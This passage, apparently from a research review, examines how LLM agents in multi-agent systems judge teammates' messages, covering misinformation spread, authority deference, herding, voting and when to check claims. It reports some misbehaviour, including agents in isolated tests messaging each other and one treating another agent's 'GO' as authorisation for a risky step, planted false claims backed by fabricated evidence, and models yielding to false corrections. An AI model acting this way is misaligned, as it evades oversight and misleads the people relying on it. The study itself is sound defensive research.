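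People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people who had every fact scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion, 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when it had every fact. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to reason about what others might know but haven't yet said. To find out where the process breaks down, they changed it in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

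| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Free discussion** | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| **An extra agent summarises the discussion each round** | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| **Agents follow a short procedure** | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| **Software puts all of each agent's facts in its first message** | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they were shared, but they had trouble sharing them. In separate tests of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, telling the agents that their information might differ raised success only to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. So not knowing that their information differed can't be the whole explanation. Agents told to share still held facts back, which looks partly like a failure to act on what they knew.

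The short procedure starts with two rounds in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Although the procedure doesn't tell the agents that their information differs, the benchmark favours it, because the shared facts always make a wrong option look best at the start. In ordinary work the early favourite is often right, and a rule that makes everyone argue against it could do harm. Instructing one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

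All the facts in these tasks were true, so an agent could believe everything it heard without doing worse, and the near-perfect results with full disclosure required no vigilance. The experiments show that agents are poor at seeking out what their teammates know, but not how well they would judge a false private fact. That is a harder problem because, by design, nobody else in the group can contradict a private fact.

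### When a title replaces the evidence

An agent that knows its teammates' roles can also rely on them too much. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *authority deference bias*, in which agents with a title sway a decision by more than their evidence would justify. It writes each agent's report as

*r* = (*a*, *e*, ℓ)

where *a* is the recommended action, *e* is the evidence for it and ℓ is 1 if the agent has an authority label and 0 if it doesn't. In the experiment, one agent makes the same biased recommendation in two settings, and only the cues about how to treat it change. Any difference in the result must then come from the cues. The definition is a little strict for a receiver that can't examine the evidence, since a label that reliably goes with accuracy is evidence too. The paper accepts that such cues help when expertise and truth go together, and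 do harm when the expert is biased, outdated or wrong.

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how endorsements from sources at four levels of expertise affected models' answers to scientific, legal and medical problems. The more expert the source, the more its endorsement biased the models, even on problems with objective answers that a model could have worked out for itself. Steering the models away from this bias improved their performance, which suggests that the endorsements had interfered with some ability to solve the problems.

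Most earlier studies inserted a fake reference or a line such as "I am an expert" and measured one reply. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises that approach as unrealistic and follows 12-turn conversations between agents with authoritative roles and agents that play members of the public. Longer conversations model group work better because an agent may resist another agent's authority at first and defer to it later.

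Role titles deserve less weight among agents than among people. A human database expert usually has training and experience, but a developer can make an agent a "senior database expert" by typing those words into its instructions. If that agent runs on the same model as its teammates and has the same tools, they have little reason to think its reports are more accurate than their own.

Titles also mislead when an agent takes authority as a sign of knowledge, or expertise in one area as a reason to trust advice in another. The planner has authority over the upgrade, but if it says the date type is gone, the coder should ask whether the planner has read the documentation. The researcher knows the documentation, which can make its advice about backups seem more reliable than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation found a way to message each other. *Brief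 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one that treated another's "GO" as authorisation for a risky step, although the sender was only another agent in the same tests and had no authority to approve it.

### Does checking require understanding?

This suggests that an agent has to understand its task and its teammates before it can judge their messages. Here, an agent understands a task to the extent that it can work out how its verdict on a message should change when the objective, the roles or the facts change. This definition covers only what the agent can do, and leaves open whether it has anything like human comprehension. Instead of relying on the agent's understanding, a developer could train a detector on labelled examples to score messages as good or bad and block the bad ones.

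There are good reasons to use detectors. Simple classifiers that read a small model's attention caught more bad messages than a much larger model's stated ratings did. Agents often took actions they had correctly rated as harmful, so understanding protects only if it controls what the agent does. Software can enforce a detector's verdict. The hidden-profile results also support using them, because a two-stage procedure greatly raised success without giving the agents any new insight into their teammates. A list of permissions can stop the researcher from authorising a skipped backup even if no agent in the group understands what backups are for.

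The case for understanding starts from the fact that the same words can deserve opposite verdicts. Here the researcher's original message, "The new version drops the date type, so convert the date columns", stays the same except for names, and only the circumstances change:

| Circumstances | What the coder should do |
|---|---|
| **The original case** | Convert |
| **A failed upgrade costs less, because the old version can keep running** | Leave the columns alone |
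| **The tester sends it, without having run a trial** | Leave the columns alone |
| **The tester sends it, with the title "senior database expert"** | Leave the columns alone |
| **The vendor and its product have different names** | Convert |

Suppose that, in the second row, leaving the columns alone scores 60 instead of 0 when the type is gone. The threshold for converting then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so a probability of 0.53 is no longer enough. A detector that reads only the message has to give the same verdict in the first four rows, so it must get some of them wrong. One that also reads the objective and the roles could get them all right, but developers can't supply examples of every combination of objective, role and claim. The detector would have to understand the task and the roles, meaning that it could work out the right verdict for combinations it had never seen.

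The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Lists can settle questions of access and authority, and detectors can catch faults that look similar across tasks. Understanding matters most when the objective changes or the coder has to work out why a sender was wrong.

Testing a detector on new subjects would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the detector uses the task's objective and the agents' roles. The attention classifiers worked on several kinds of question, but the objective was always to give a correct answer. A detector could transfer well between such tasks by recognising vague or illogical writing, without using the objective. Developers could check by hiding the objective and the roles from the detector. If its accuracy barely fell, it wasn't relying on them.

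A more direct test would pair each case with a version in which only the objective or the sender's role differs and the right verdict is reversed. A pair should count as passed only if the system gets both versions right. A system that ignores the change would get one version right every time, so its accuracy on individual cases would be 50%, but it would pass none of the pairs. Random guessing would pass a quarter of them. The test also needs cases like the last row, where only the names differ, because otherwise a system that changed its verdict whenever anything changed would look as if it understood.

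## Whether discussion and voting catch false messages

A coder that can't judge the researcher's report on its own can ask the other agents. They might all discuss the report until they agree, or each give a verdict and follow the majority. Either method can correct one agent's error, as long as most of the others don't make it too.

### What a majority adds

Suppose three agents each judge a message correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such agents, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and in a large enough group it would almost never be wrong.

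A shared source removes much of this benefit. Suppose all the agents rely on one documentation site. When the site is wrong, every agent is wrong, and when it is right, each agent still makes its own independent mistakes. Each agent is right 80% of the time overall, as before, but the majority does worse:

| How often the shared site is wrong | Three agents | Five agents | Very many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
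| **Never** | 89.6% | 94.2% | Nearly 100% |
| **10% of the time** | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90% |
| **20% of the time** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Adding agents cannot make the majority more reliable than the site. The agents also all agree whenever the site misleads them, so a coder that takes agreement as a sign of truth would be very confident in their wrong answer. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies this in a simulated market by varying the share of documents that trading agents retrieve in common.

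Agents can also share errors without sharing a source, because developers often run a whole group on one model. IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* describes tests of six medical multi-agent systems on 3,600 cases. The best systems were right about 90% of the time on some simpler datasets, but the top score was about 27% on cases that needed specialist knowledge. Most of the systems used the same model for every agent, so when that model lacked the relevant knowledge, none of the agents had it.

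A standard formula in statistics converts *n* opinions with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. If it is 0.2, three agents are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, ten to 3.6, and no group to more than five. Shehata and Li (2026) claim to prove in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law* that in groups dominated by one family of models, adding agents makes errors more stable instead of making the truth more likely. Their evidence is 36 experiments on three benchmarks, which can support such a pattern but not establish a law.

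The database group has a more basic problem with voting. Only the researcher has read the documentation, so the other agents' votes give the coder no new evidence unless the tester has run a trial.

### Honest agents with a false passage

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which no agent tries to deceive, but some have read false information. It uses questions from three existing benchmarks, which cover common sense, moral judgement and facts that take several steps to work out.

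For each of 1,142 questions, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement that pointed to a wrong answer. It then rewrote the statement in eight styles, including rumour, satire, propaganda and conspiracy theory. The resulting dataset, MINT, has 10,278 misleading passages. For comparison, Becker and colleagues prepared relevant true passages, irrelevant passages and filler text with no content.

The experiments used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B). A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Irrelevant or empty passages typically lowered it by at most 6 points, though an irrelevant falsehood lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on the moral questions by 19 points. Style made little difference. A conspiracy theory did about as much harm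 as the plain false statement, so a filter that looks for sensational writing would miss many harmful passages.

The passages varied a lot in strength. Two other models checked whether each one contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one, and most passages failed. On the two benchmarks with only two possible answers, the passages that passed did three to seven times as much damage as the rest. Becker and colleagues used only passages that passed in their group experiments, so those results apply to unusually effective misinformation.

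### Debate compared with a silent vote

In each debate, three copies of one model discussed a question for up to five turns. None, one, two or all three had read the same false passage, and no agent was warned that a passage might be false. In some debates the agents voted anonymously after the third turn, and continued if they tied. In others the group adopted the last speaker's final answer, which the study calls consensus, although the other agents may not have agreed.

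A group like this can look robust simply because the informed agents outnumber the misinformed one. Suppose an informed agent is right 80% of the time and a misinformed one 40% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they vote without exchanging a word, the majority is right this often:

| Misinformed agents | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| **None of three** | 89.6% |
| **One of three** | 76.8% |
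| **Two of three** | 54.4% |
| **Three of three** | 35.2% |

Reading the passage lowers an agent's score by 40 points, but one misinformed agent lowers the group's score by only about 13, even without discussion. To find out what discussion adds, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote held without discussion. They put the question to three separate copies of the same model, gave the passage to as many copies as had it in the debate, and took the majority answer.

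With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debaters voted. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points when the debaters voted and up to 29 when they decided by consensus. Debate helped GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS on all three benchmarks, but it helped Llama 3.3 only on the moral questions and, when all three agents had read the passage, on the factual ones. On the common-sense questions, Llama 3.3 did 7 points worse with debate than with the silent vote.

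Despite these gains, when all three agents had read the passage, the group finished 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it. This matters for the database group because a researcher that sends its false report to everyone exposes the whole group to it at once.

Without misinformation, debate and the silent vote were nearly always indistinguishable. The silent vote changed accuracy by at most 4 points compared with a single agent, whereas a vote among three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would raise it by almost 10. This is probably because copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, about ten times as many as the silent vote.

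Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, reached the harsher conclusion that debates between copies of one model often did worse on hard benchmarks than a single isolated model, because agents gave in to each other and settled on errors. We can't infer much from these results about groups that mix models, which Becker and colleagues didn't test. Mixing may help, since *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that small biases in individual models can grow into a biased group decision, and that variety among the agents reduces this effect.

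### Why one misinformed agent changes minds

Becker and colleagues found that an agent with a false passage to cite was no more persuasive than an uninformed agent. When an uninformed agent disagreed with another agent, it was no more likely to switch to the other agent's answer if that agent was misinformed, and between the first and second turns it was less likely to, in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the reason is that an uninformed agent on the other side of a disagreement usually has the right answer, which is easier to defend.

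The misinformed agent has more influence because it disagrees more often. It disagreed with a given teammate in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. Suppose a teammate switches to the misinformed agent's answer in 20% of their disagreements, and to an informed agent's answer in 30%. If the misinformed agent disagrees with the teammate in 80% of cases and the informed agent does so in 20%, the teammate switches to the misinformed agent's answer in 16% of all cases and to the informed agent's answer in 6%.

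Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer more often when it spoke last in the turn (24% to 62% of the time) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Some of this difference may arise because agents that still disagree after the misinformed agent has spoken first have already considered its answer and rejected it.

This also affects the choice between voting and consensus. With one misinformed agent, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on the moral questions and, for GPT-OSS, on the common-sense ones. Most of that advantage came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last and so decided the answer alone. When all three agents were misinformed, consensus did about as well as voting or beat it by up to 9 points. Becker and colleagues think that having a last speaker weigh the whole exchange can work better than counting votes.

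A developer rarely knows how many agents have read something false, so advice that depends on this number is hard to follow. Changing the speaking order is more practical, but every debate in the study kept the same order from turn to turn, so the study doesn't show how much rotating it would help.

Informed agents mostly won by outvoting the misinformed ones, not by convincing them. In debates between five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. So a group can reach the right decision while one of its members still accepts the falsehood. If that member writes the code, it may act on the falsehood in the next step.

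### A warning helps more than a verifier

Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to the agents' instructions warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When only one agent had read it, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in some cases and made little difference where the informed majority was already winning.

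Under voting, the warning caused no statistically significant drop in scores when the passage was true or absent. Changes ranged from a 6-point loss to a 3-point gain, but with fewer than 200 questions per benchmark, a real loss of a few points would be hard to detect. In *Under the Influence*, a similar warning lowered agents' scores by almost 16 points when their advisors were helpful. Those advisors knew the right answer, so an agent that discounted their advice lost valuable help, while agents in the MINT debates could often answer without the passage.

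The verifier, an extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, did worse. It changed 2% to 25% of final answers but did not raise accuracy for any model on any benchmark. On the moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama 3.3 and 8 points for GLM-4.7.

Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the verifier's list arrives after the agents have stated their solutions. The claim checks tested by Xie and colleagues came earlier, as did the corrections in ARGUS and STAR, and all three reduced the damage. This fits the timing explanation but doesn't prove it, because the systems also differ in what their checkers know and whether software can block a message. Running the same verifier before the first turn would be a better test.

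For the database group, these results favour putting the warning in the researcher's instructions, where it can affect how the researcher reads the vendor's pages. The coder receives the doubtful claims from those pages later, in a report that presents them as a teammate's confident statements.

### Critics and conflict-resolvers

Some developers build criticism into the discussion from the start. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, revived a design from the 1980s in which experts work around a shared blackboard. Every agent reads the whole public board and writes its messages there, and a control unit, also a language model, chooses which agents act next. Besides experts generated for the question, the group has a planner and a decider that ends the work when it sees a solution. Three other agents look after the quality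 of the messages:

- The critic points out errors and makes the agents responsible think again.
- The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other. Their senders discuss the conflict, in private if necessary, and each posts a new message.
- The cleaner removes messages that it considers useless or redundant.

The conflict-resolver could notice that the tester's trial results contradict the researcher's report even if the coder never compared them. If no message contradicts the report, the critic has to recognise the error from its own knowledge.

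The system averaged 81.7% on six benchmarks, only slightly more than the 80.1% that one of its two models, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored alone with step-by-step reasoning. The benchmarks contain no planted falsehoods, so these scores don't measure how well the critic would catch one. On a general-knowledge benchmark, all the agents agreed on 89.8% of the questions, but the system answered only about 85% correctly, so every agent must have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 4% of the questions.

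If the decider hasn't produced an answer after four rounds, every agent gives one and the software picks the answer *a* with the highest total similarity to the others:

*V*(*a*ᵢ) = Σ sim(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), summed over all other answers *j*

This works like a vote, except that near-identical answers support each other. A lone agent with the right answer loses, however good its evidence.

A blackboard also shows a false message to every agent. A cleaner could delete a second independent report because it looks redundant, even though it is valuable evidence.

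### How the shape of the network matters

In most other designs, each agent hears only some of its teammates. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how the arrangement of channels between agents affects the spread of a falsehood. They built groups of six agents, nearly always on GPT-4o-mini, and told one in each group to give wrong answers and support them with plausible reasoning. Each agent first answered alone, then in each of nine more turns read its neighbours' latest answers and reconsidered its own.

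These are the five honest agents' average accuracies in the first and tenth turns:

| Arrangement | Simple facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain** | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| **Ring** | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| **Tree** | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| **Star** | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
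| **Everyone linked to everyone** | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

In 14 of the 15 cases, the honest agents would have done better to keep their first answers. Their accuracy fell most on simple factual questions, which they had almost always answered correctly at first. In mathematics it fell by only 1 to 5 points, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation by redoing it, while a confident teammate can make it doubt a fact it can only recall.

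In Yu and colleagues' tests, the group in which every agent is linked to every other lost less accuracy on simple facts than the ring, the tree or the star, and lost the least in mathematics. The star has only five links but did worst on both facts and common sense. These results don't fit well with Yu and colleagues' conclusion that highly connected groups are more vulnerable. A more likely problem is dependence on one central agent, which relays everything the others hear. In the tests of stubborn agents described earlier, Abedini and colleagues also found that attackers were most effective at the centre of a group.

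The chain resisted false messages best on factual questions, but corrections travel along the same channels as falsehoods. A chain would therefore also delay the right answer if the only agent that had it were at one end.

In a simplified mathematical model from *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026), the benefit of a larger group depends on how widely agents spread their attention. If agents give real weight to only a few of the messages in their context, the effective number of independent opinions stays limited however large the group becomes. Wide attention lets a group benefit from its size, but only when channels run both ways and every agent has the same number of them. A star doesn't meet that condition, because its central agent has more channels than the rest. This may be one reason why the star's accuracy in Yu and colleagues' tests fell from 75.0% to 71.1%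 as they added honest agents.

### Herding

Agents in a group can also make the same mistake when none of them is lying or arguing for a position. *Herd Behavior* (2025) examines whether language-model agents, like people, tend to follow the crowd, sometimes against their own judgement. Economists showed in the 1990s that sensible agents can herd too.

Suppose agents take turns judging a message that is equally likely to be true or false. Each agent has its own evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and sees the earlier agents' verdicts but not their evidence. If the first two agree, the third should give the same verdict even when its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth agent then learns nothing from the third's verdict, so it should also follow the first two, and so should every later agent.

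The first two agents are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two agents are in the same position. The whole group is therefore wrong in about 6% of cases (0.04 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04)). A thousand agents deciding this way are about as reliable as five that vote independently.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly current models herd. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The new version used 48 computer-generated songs, which the agents knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend.

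For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents made their choices without seeing anyone else's. Another 16 groups of 720 agents worked separately from each other, and each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received from earlier agents in its group. In eight of these groups the songs also appeared in order of popularity. Hashemi and colleagues then measured how far each group's recommendations had moved from those of the agents that chose alone:

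*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*) ÷ *q*(*i*)), summed over all songs *i*

Here *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of the group's recommendations, and *q*(*i*) is its share among the agents that chose alone. *D* is zero when the two sets of shares match.

All 13 models herded. The average *D* was about nine times as high as for people in Music Lab when agents saw the counts with the songs in random order, and about four times as high when the songs appeared in order of popularity. For 12 models with random order and all 13 with ranking, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did. People's early errors tended to correct themselves as more choices came in, but this happened less among the models.

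Stronger models herded less. With ranked songs, GPT-5's figure was close to the human one, while the small model Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high. The comparison is rough, since people heard the songs and the agents only read lyrics. The experiment also measures how much agents copy each other, not how often copying leads them to believe something false, because a song can't be true or false. A group checking a factual claim might copy less, because its members could look for evidence.

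In August 2026, ScienceAlert reported another test of herding with no correct answer. Agents saw everyone else's current choices and chose again, without remembering earlier rounds or being told to agree. Most models still moved towards the more popular option, and with the more capable models, groups of 1,000 or more could agree on a single choice. Greater capability reduced conformity with the songs, but it may not do so in every setting.

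A group can limit herding by recording each agent's verdict before showing it anyone else's, as the silent vote does. But a silent vote also stops agents from exchanging evidence, which they must do to solve the evacuation tasks described earlier. Agents could instead record their verdicts, share what they have observed, and only then reveal the verdicts. If the tester reports its trial bookings before it knows what the others think, the coder gets new evidence instead of another vote.

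The recorded verdicts would also help with a problem that *Phantom Consensus* (2026) describes, in which agents publicly agree on something their private judgements don't support. In its benchmark, agents first decide privately. They then see ambiguous public signals, make a public decision and guess what the others privately believe. An agent that guesses wrong may give up a correct judgement to join a majority that doesn't exist. In the database group, the planner might answer the researcher's report with "Noted, please plan accordingly", and the tester might say nothing. The coder could take both as agreement and convert the columns, although neither the planner nor the tester had judged the claim.

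## Choosing to accept, check, ask or ignore

If no other agent has judged the researcher's report, the coder has to choose a response on its own. It can convert the columns or dismiss the report right away, or it can look for more evidence before deciding. Looking for more evidence is often the best choice when the probability is as close to the threshold as 0.53.

### Five possible responses

An agent can respond to a message in five ways:

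| Response | When it makes sense | In the database group |
|---|---|---|
| **Act on it** | The claim is probable enough, and a check would cost more than it gains. | The tester proves that the date trials passed, so the coder continues. |
| **Check it** | A source or a test could change the decision. | The coder runs a trial upgrade on a copy of the database. |
| **Ask for grounds** | The sender may have evidence that it left out. | The coder asks the researcher for the exact passage and version number. |
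| **Hold it as unconfirmed** | The decision can wait. | The coder makes the backup first and returns to the dates later. |
| **Discard it** | Believing it would change nothing, or it is too improbable to be worth checking. | The coder ignores the name of the new version. |

An agent can discard an irrelevant message without checking whether it is true. If the message is relevant, the agent uses the evidence for the claim and the sender's record to estimate the probability that the claim is true. The agent then decides whether that probability is high enough to act on or whether to find out more.

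Suspending judgment on a message is harder for a language model than for a person, because an unconfirmed claim in the model's context can still affect its later plans. A safer approach is for software to keep the claim in a separate list, with a note of what would confirm it and when the agent has to decide.

### When a check is worth its cost

An agent should make a check when the expected gain is greater than the cost. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, write this rule in a form that goes back to Howard's work on the value of information. The agent chooses the option *e* with the highest value of

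E[*V*(*I*ₑ) | *I*, *e*] − *c*(*e*)

Here *I* is the evidence the agent has now, *I*ₑ is the evidence it would have after *e*, *V* is the expected score of the best action it could choose with the given evidence, and *c*(*e*) is the penalty for *e*. One option for *e* is to commit immediately, which adds no evidence and has no penalty.

After the researcher's report, the coder's best immediate action is to convert the columns, with an expected score of 51.8. Suppose that it could first find out for certain whether the date type is gone. It would convert the columns if the type is gone and leave them alone if it isn't, so its expected score would be

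(0.529 × 80) + (0.471 × 100) = 89.4

The check is therefore worth up to 89.4 − 51.8 = 37.6 points. We can also calculate this from the chance of a mistake. Either mistake loses 80 points, and a coder that converts the columns immediately has a 47% chance of being wrong, so a perfect check saves 80 × 0.47 = 37.6 points on average.

Small errors in the coder's estimates also affect the case for checking much less than they affect the choice between the two actions. A false-alarm rate of 25% instead of 20% would reverse that choice, but it would only raise the value of a perfect check from 37.6 to 37.9 points. Even uncertain estimates can therefore be enough to show that the coder should check.

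### Imperfect checks

Real checks make mistakes. The trial upgrade described earlier gives the right result 95% of the time, whether or not the type is gone. This is what it would be worth at different probabilities, before subtracting its cost:

| Probability that the type is gone | Best immediate action | Value of a perfect check | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | Leave the columns alone | 4.0 | 0 |
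| **0.20, before any report** | Leave the columns alone | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| **0.53, after the report** | Convert | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| **0.92, after a report from a very reliable researcher** | Convert | 6.5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, running the trial wouldn't help the coder even if it used no resources, because a failed trial would raise the probability only to 0.5, which would give the coder no reason to change its decision.

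After the researcher's report, a check that is right with probability *a* is worth 80*a* − 42.4 points. It has value only if it is right more than 53% of the time, because the coder would be right that often by converting the columns without checking.

Suppose the trial delays the upgrade and this costs 10 points. The coder should then run it when the probability is between 0.175 and 0.825. Below that range it should leave the columns alone, and above it the coder should convert them. Software can apply these two cut-offs without asking the model to do any arithmetic. These are the average scores per upgrade for four policies, after subtracting the cost of any trials:

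| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Discard every report** | 80.0 |
| **Act on every report** | 81.6 |
| **Ignore the researcher and run a trial before every upgrade** | 82.0 |
| **Run a trial only after a report** | 89.6 |

The researcher's messages add only 1.6 points if the coder acts on them directly, but 9.6 points if it uses them to decide when to run a trial. So an unreliable sender can still be useful to a receiver that can check its messages, even if acting on them directly helps little.

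### Deadlines and permanent damage

A deadline lowers the value of a check that may not finish in time. If the trial has a 60% chance of finishing before the coder has to choose, it is worth 0.6 × 33.6 = 20.2 points, which is still more than the 10 points lost by running it. With a 25% chance, it is worth only 8.4 points, and the coder shouldn't start it. The coder should then convert the columns based on the report alone, because ignoring the message and leaving the columns unchanged has a lower expected score.

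Asking a quick question can be better than running a slow test. Suppose the coder asks the researcher for the exact passage, and the answer would correctly indicate whether the claim is true 85% of the time but lose 1 point to delay. Asking would gain 25.6 points, or 24.6 after subtracting the delay, compared with 23.6 for the trial, so the coder should ask first. After that, the trial would add about 7 points if the answer supports the claim and about 9 if it doesn't. It would no longer be worth running, because running it loses 10 points.

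The benefit of checking also depends on whether the coder can undo a mistake. In the original example, converting the columns needlessly scores 20. Suppose instead that the coder has a backup and would notice the error in time to restore it, for a score of 90. Or suppose that the conversion destroys the original dates permanently and scores −60, which is worse than a failed upgrade:

| A needless conversion | Probability needed to convert | Best immediate action at 0.53 | Value of a perfect check |
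|---|---|---|---|
| **Can be undone (90)** | 0.11 | Convert | 4.7 |
| **Does serious harm (20)** | 0.50 | Convert | 37.6 |
| **Does permanent harm (−60)** | 0.67 | Leave the columns alone | 42.4 |

With a dependable backup, the coder can act and watch the result. But the backup protects the group only if somebody notices a mistake soon enough. If nobody would notice until a monthly report three weeks later, restoring the backup would erase three weeks of bookings, so the coder should treat the conversion as irreversible and check before acting.

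### Getting the missing evidence

Checks like these are what cognitive scientists call *epistemic actions*, which improve the evidence for a later choice without directly advancing the task. Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Rubik's Cube. Turning one face changes the puzzle, while turning the whole cube in the hand only reveals the hidden sides. An agent that can see one side can't work out the colours on the others by reasoning for longer. They distinguish three ways to improve the evidence, and the coder could use all of them:

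- **Acquire** evidence it doesn't have, by opening the release notes or asking the researcher which version they cover.
- **Transform** evidence it already has, for example by putting the notes for the old and new versions side by side so that a missing data type stands out.
- **Probe** the system to produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. The coder could upgrade two copies of the database that differ only in whether their date columns have become text.

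The matched copies are better than a single trial because they help show the cause of a failure. If the upgrade fails only on the copy that still has the date columns, those columns are probably the cause. A failure on both copies probably has another cause.

An agent can choose only from the checks its tools allow. A coding agent without a spare copy of the database can't run a trial, however accurately it estimates the trial's value. Liu and colleagues therefore put much of the responsibility on whoever designs the agent's tools and surroundings. They report no experiments but propose a useful one, in which researchers would tell one agent to make the check it needs and give another the same check without saying when to use it. The difference between the two agents' results would show how well agents notice that their evidence is inadequate.

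When an agent lacks the evidence to judge another agent's message, the sender has often left it out. A summary can omit its source or hide a disagreement, and the receiver can't recover either by reasoning alone. It can ask the sender for the source or ask a specific question. "Are you sure?" is a poor question for the coder to ask the researcher, because an agent that has misread a page may be just as sure as one that has read it correctly. Asking for the exact passage, the version number and the date of the page is better, because the coder can compare the answer with the planner's instructions and the page itself.

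Asking a sender for its grounds helps only if the answer depends on whether the claim is true. It is less useful when the sender may be adversarial, because such a sender can invent a passage to support its claim. A question can also change the sender's behaviour, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the coder may learn how the researcher acts when questioned rather than how it usually acts.

Asking other teammates to confirm the claim has its own risks. Microsoft observed that attackers in a network of agents could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, which other agents then supported with convincing but fabricated evidence. Attackers could also take over the process the agents used to check each other's claims. When the stakes are high, the coder is safer running its own test than relying on a teammate's confirmation.

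Agents sometimes ask for more information. In Basta and colleagues' study of correction and manipulation, models asked the simulated user clarifying questions in 16.9% of the conversations about answers. The user followed a script and never replied to the questions, so the study can't show whether replies would have helped.

### Discarding good messages

Much of the research on misleading messages measures how often agents accept them. But wrongly discarding a true report hurts the coder's work as much as acting on a false one. When advisors were helpful, for example, agents using the vigilance harness had a success rate about 17 points lower than they would have had by following the advice.

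*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups into 14 types. Ignoring another agent's input was among the rarer types, and was less common than failing to ask for clarification. Agents may still undervalue good messages more often than this suggests, because an agent can read a message and give it too little weight without leaving any sign of this in the transcript.

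Basta and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. For each model, they screened 1,860 questions and kept up to 150 that it consistently got right and 150 that it consistently got wrong. The simulated user might claim expertise, repeat itself, or name a textbook without describing its contents, but it gave no reasoning.

When the user was wrong, the two GPT-6 models gave in in at most 25% of conversations, the three Ministral models in 53% to 81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%. Every model outside the GPT-6 family accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, so a test that included only those would have given Llama a high score. Llama's mistakes were clearly due to pressure, since it changed only 4% of its right answers when the user simply asked it to double-check.

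The sensitivity measure *d′*, introduced earlier, was between 1.5 and 1.8 for the GPT-6 models and below 0.9 for DeepSeek and the Ministral models. A second measure, bias, shows how readily a model gives way overall:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

As before, *H* is the share of good corrections a model accepts and *F* is the share of bad ones it accepts. A negative *c* means the model accepts corrections readily, and a positive *c* means it is reluctant to. In the earlier example, the model that accepts 90% of good corrections and 80% of bad ones has a *c* of about −1.1, while the one that accepts 50% and 10% has a *c* of about 0.6. An instruction can change *c* a great deal without improving *d′*, in which case the model accepts fewer bad corrections but rejects more good ones, or the reverse.

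The instruction to revise only on verifiable evidence had roughly this effect on GPT-6 Luna, which then made fewer good and bad changes alike. Llama was the one model whose discrimination improved, but at a high price. These are its results when the user claimed authority:

| | User wrong: Llama gives way | User right: Llama gives way |
|---|---|---|
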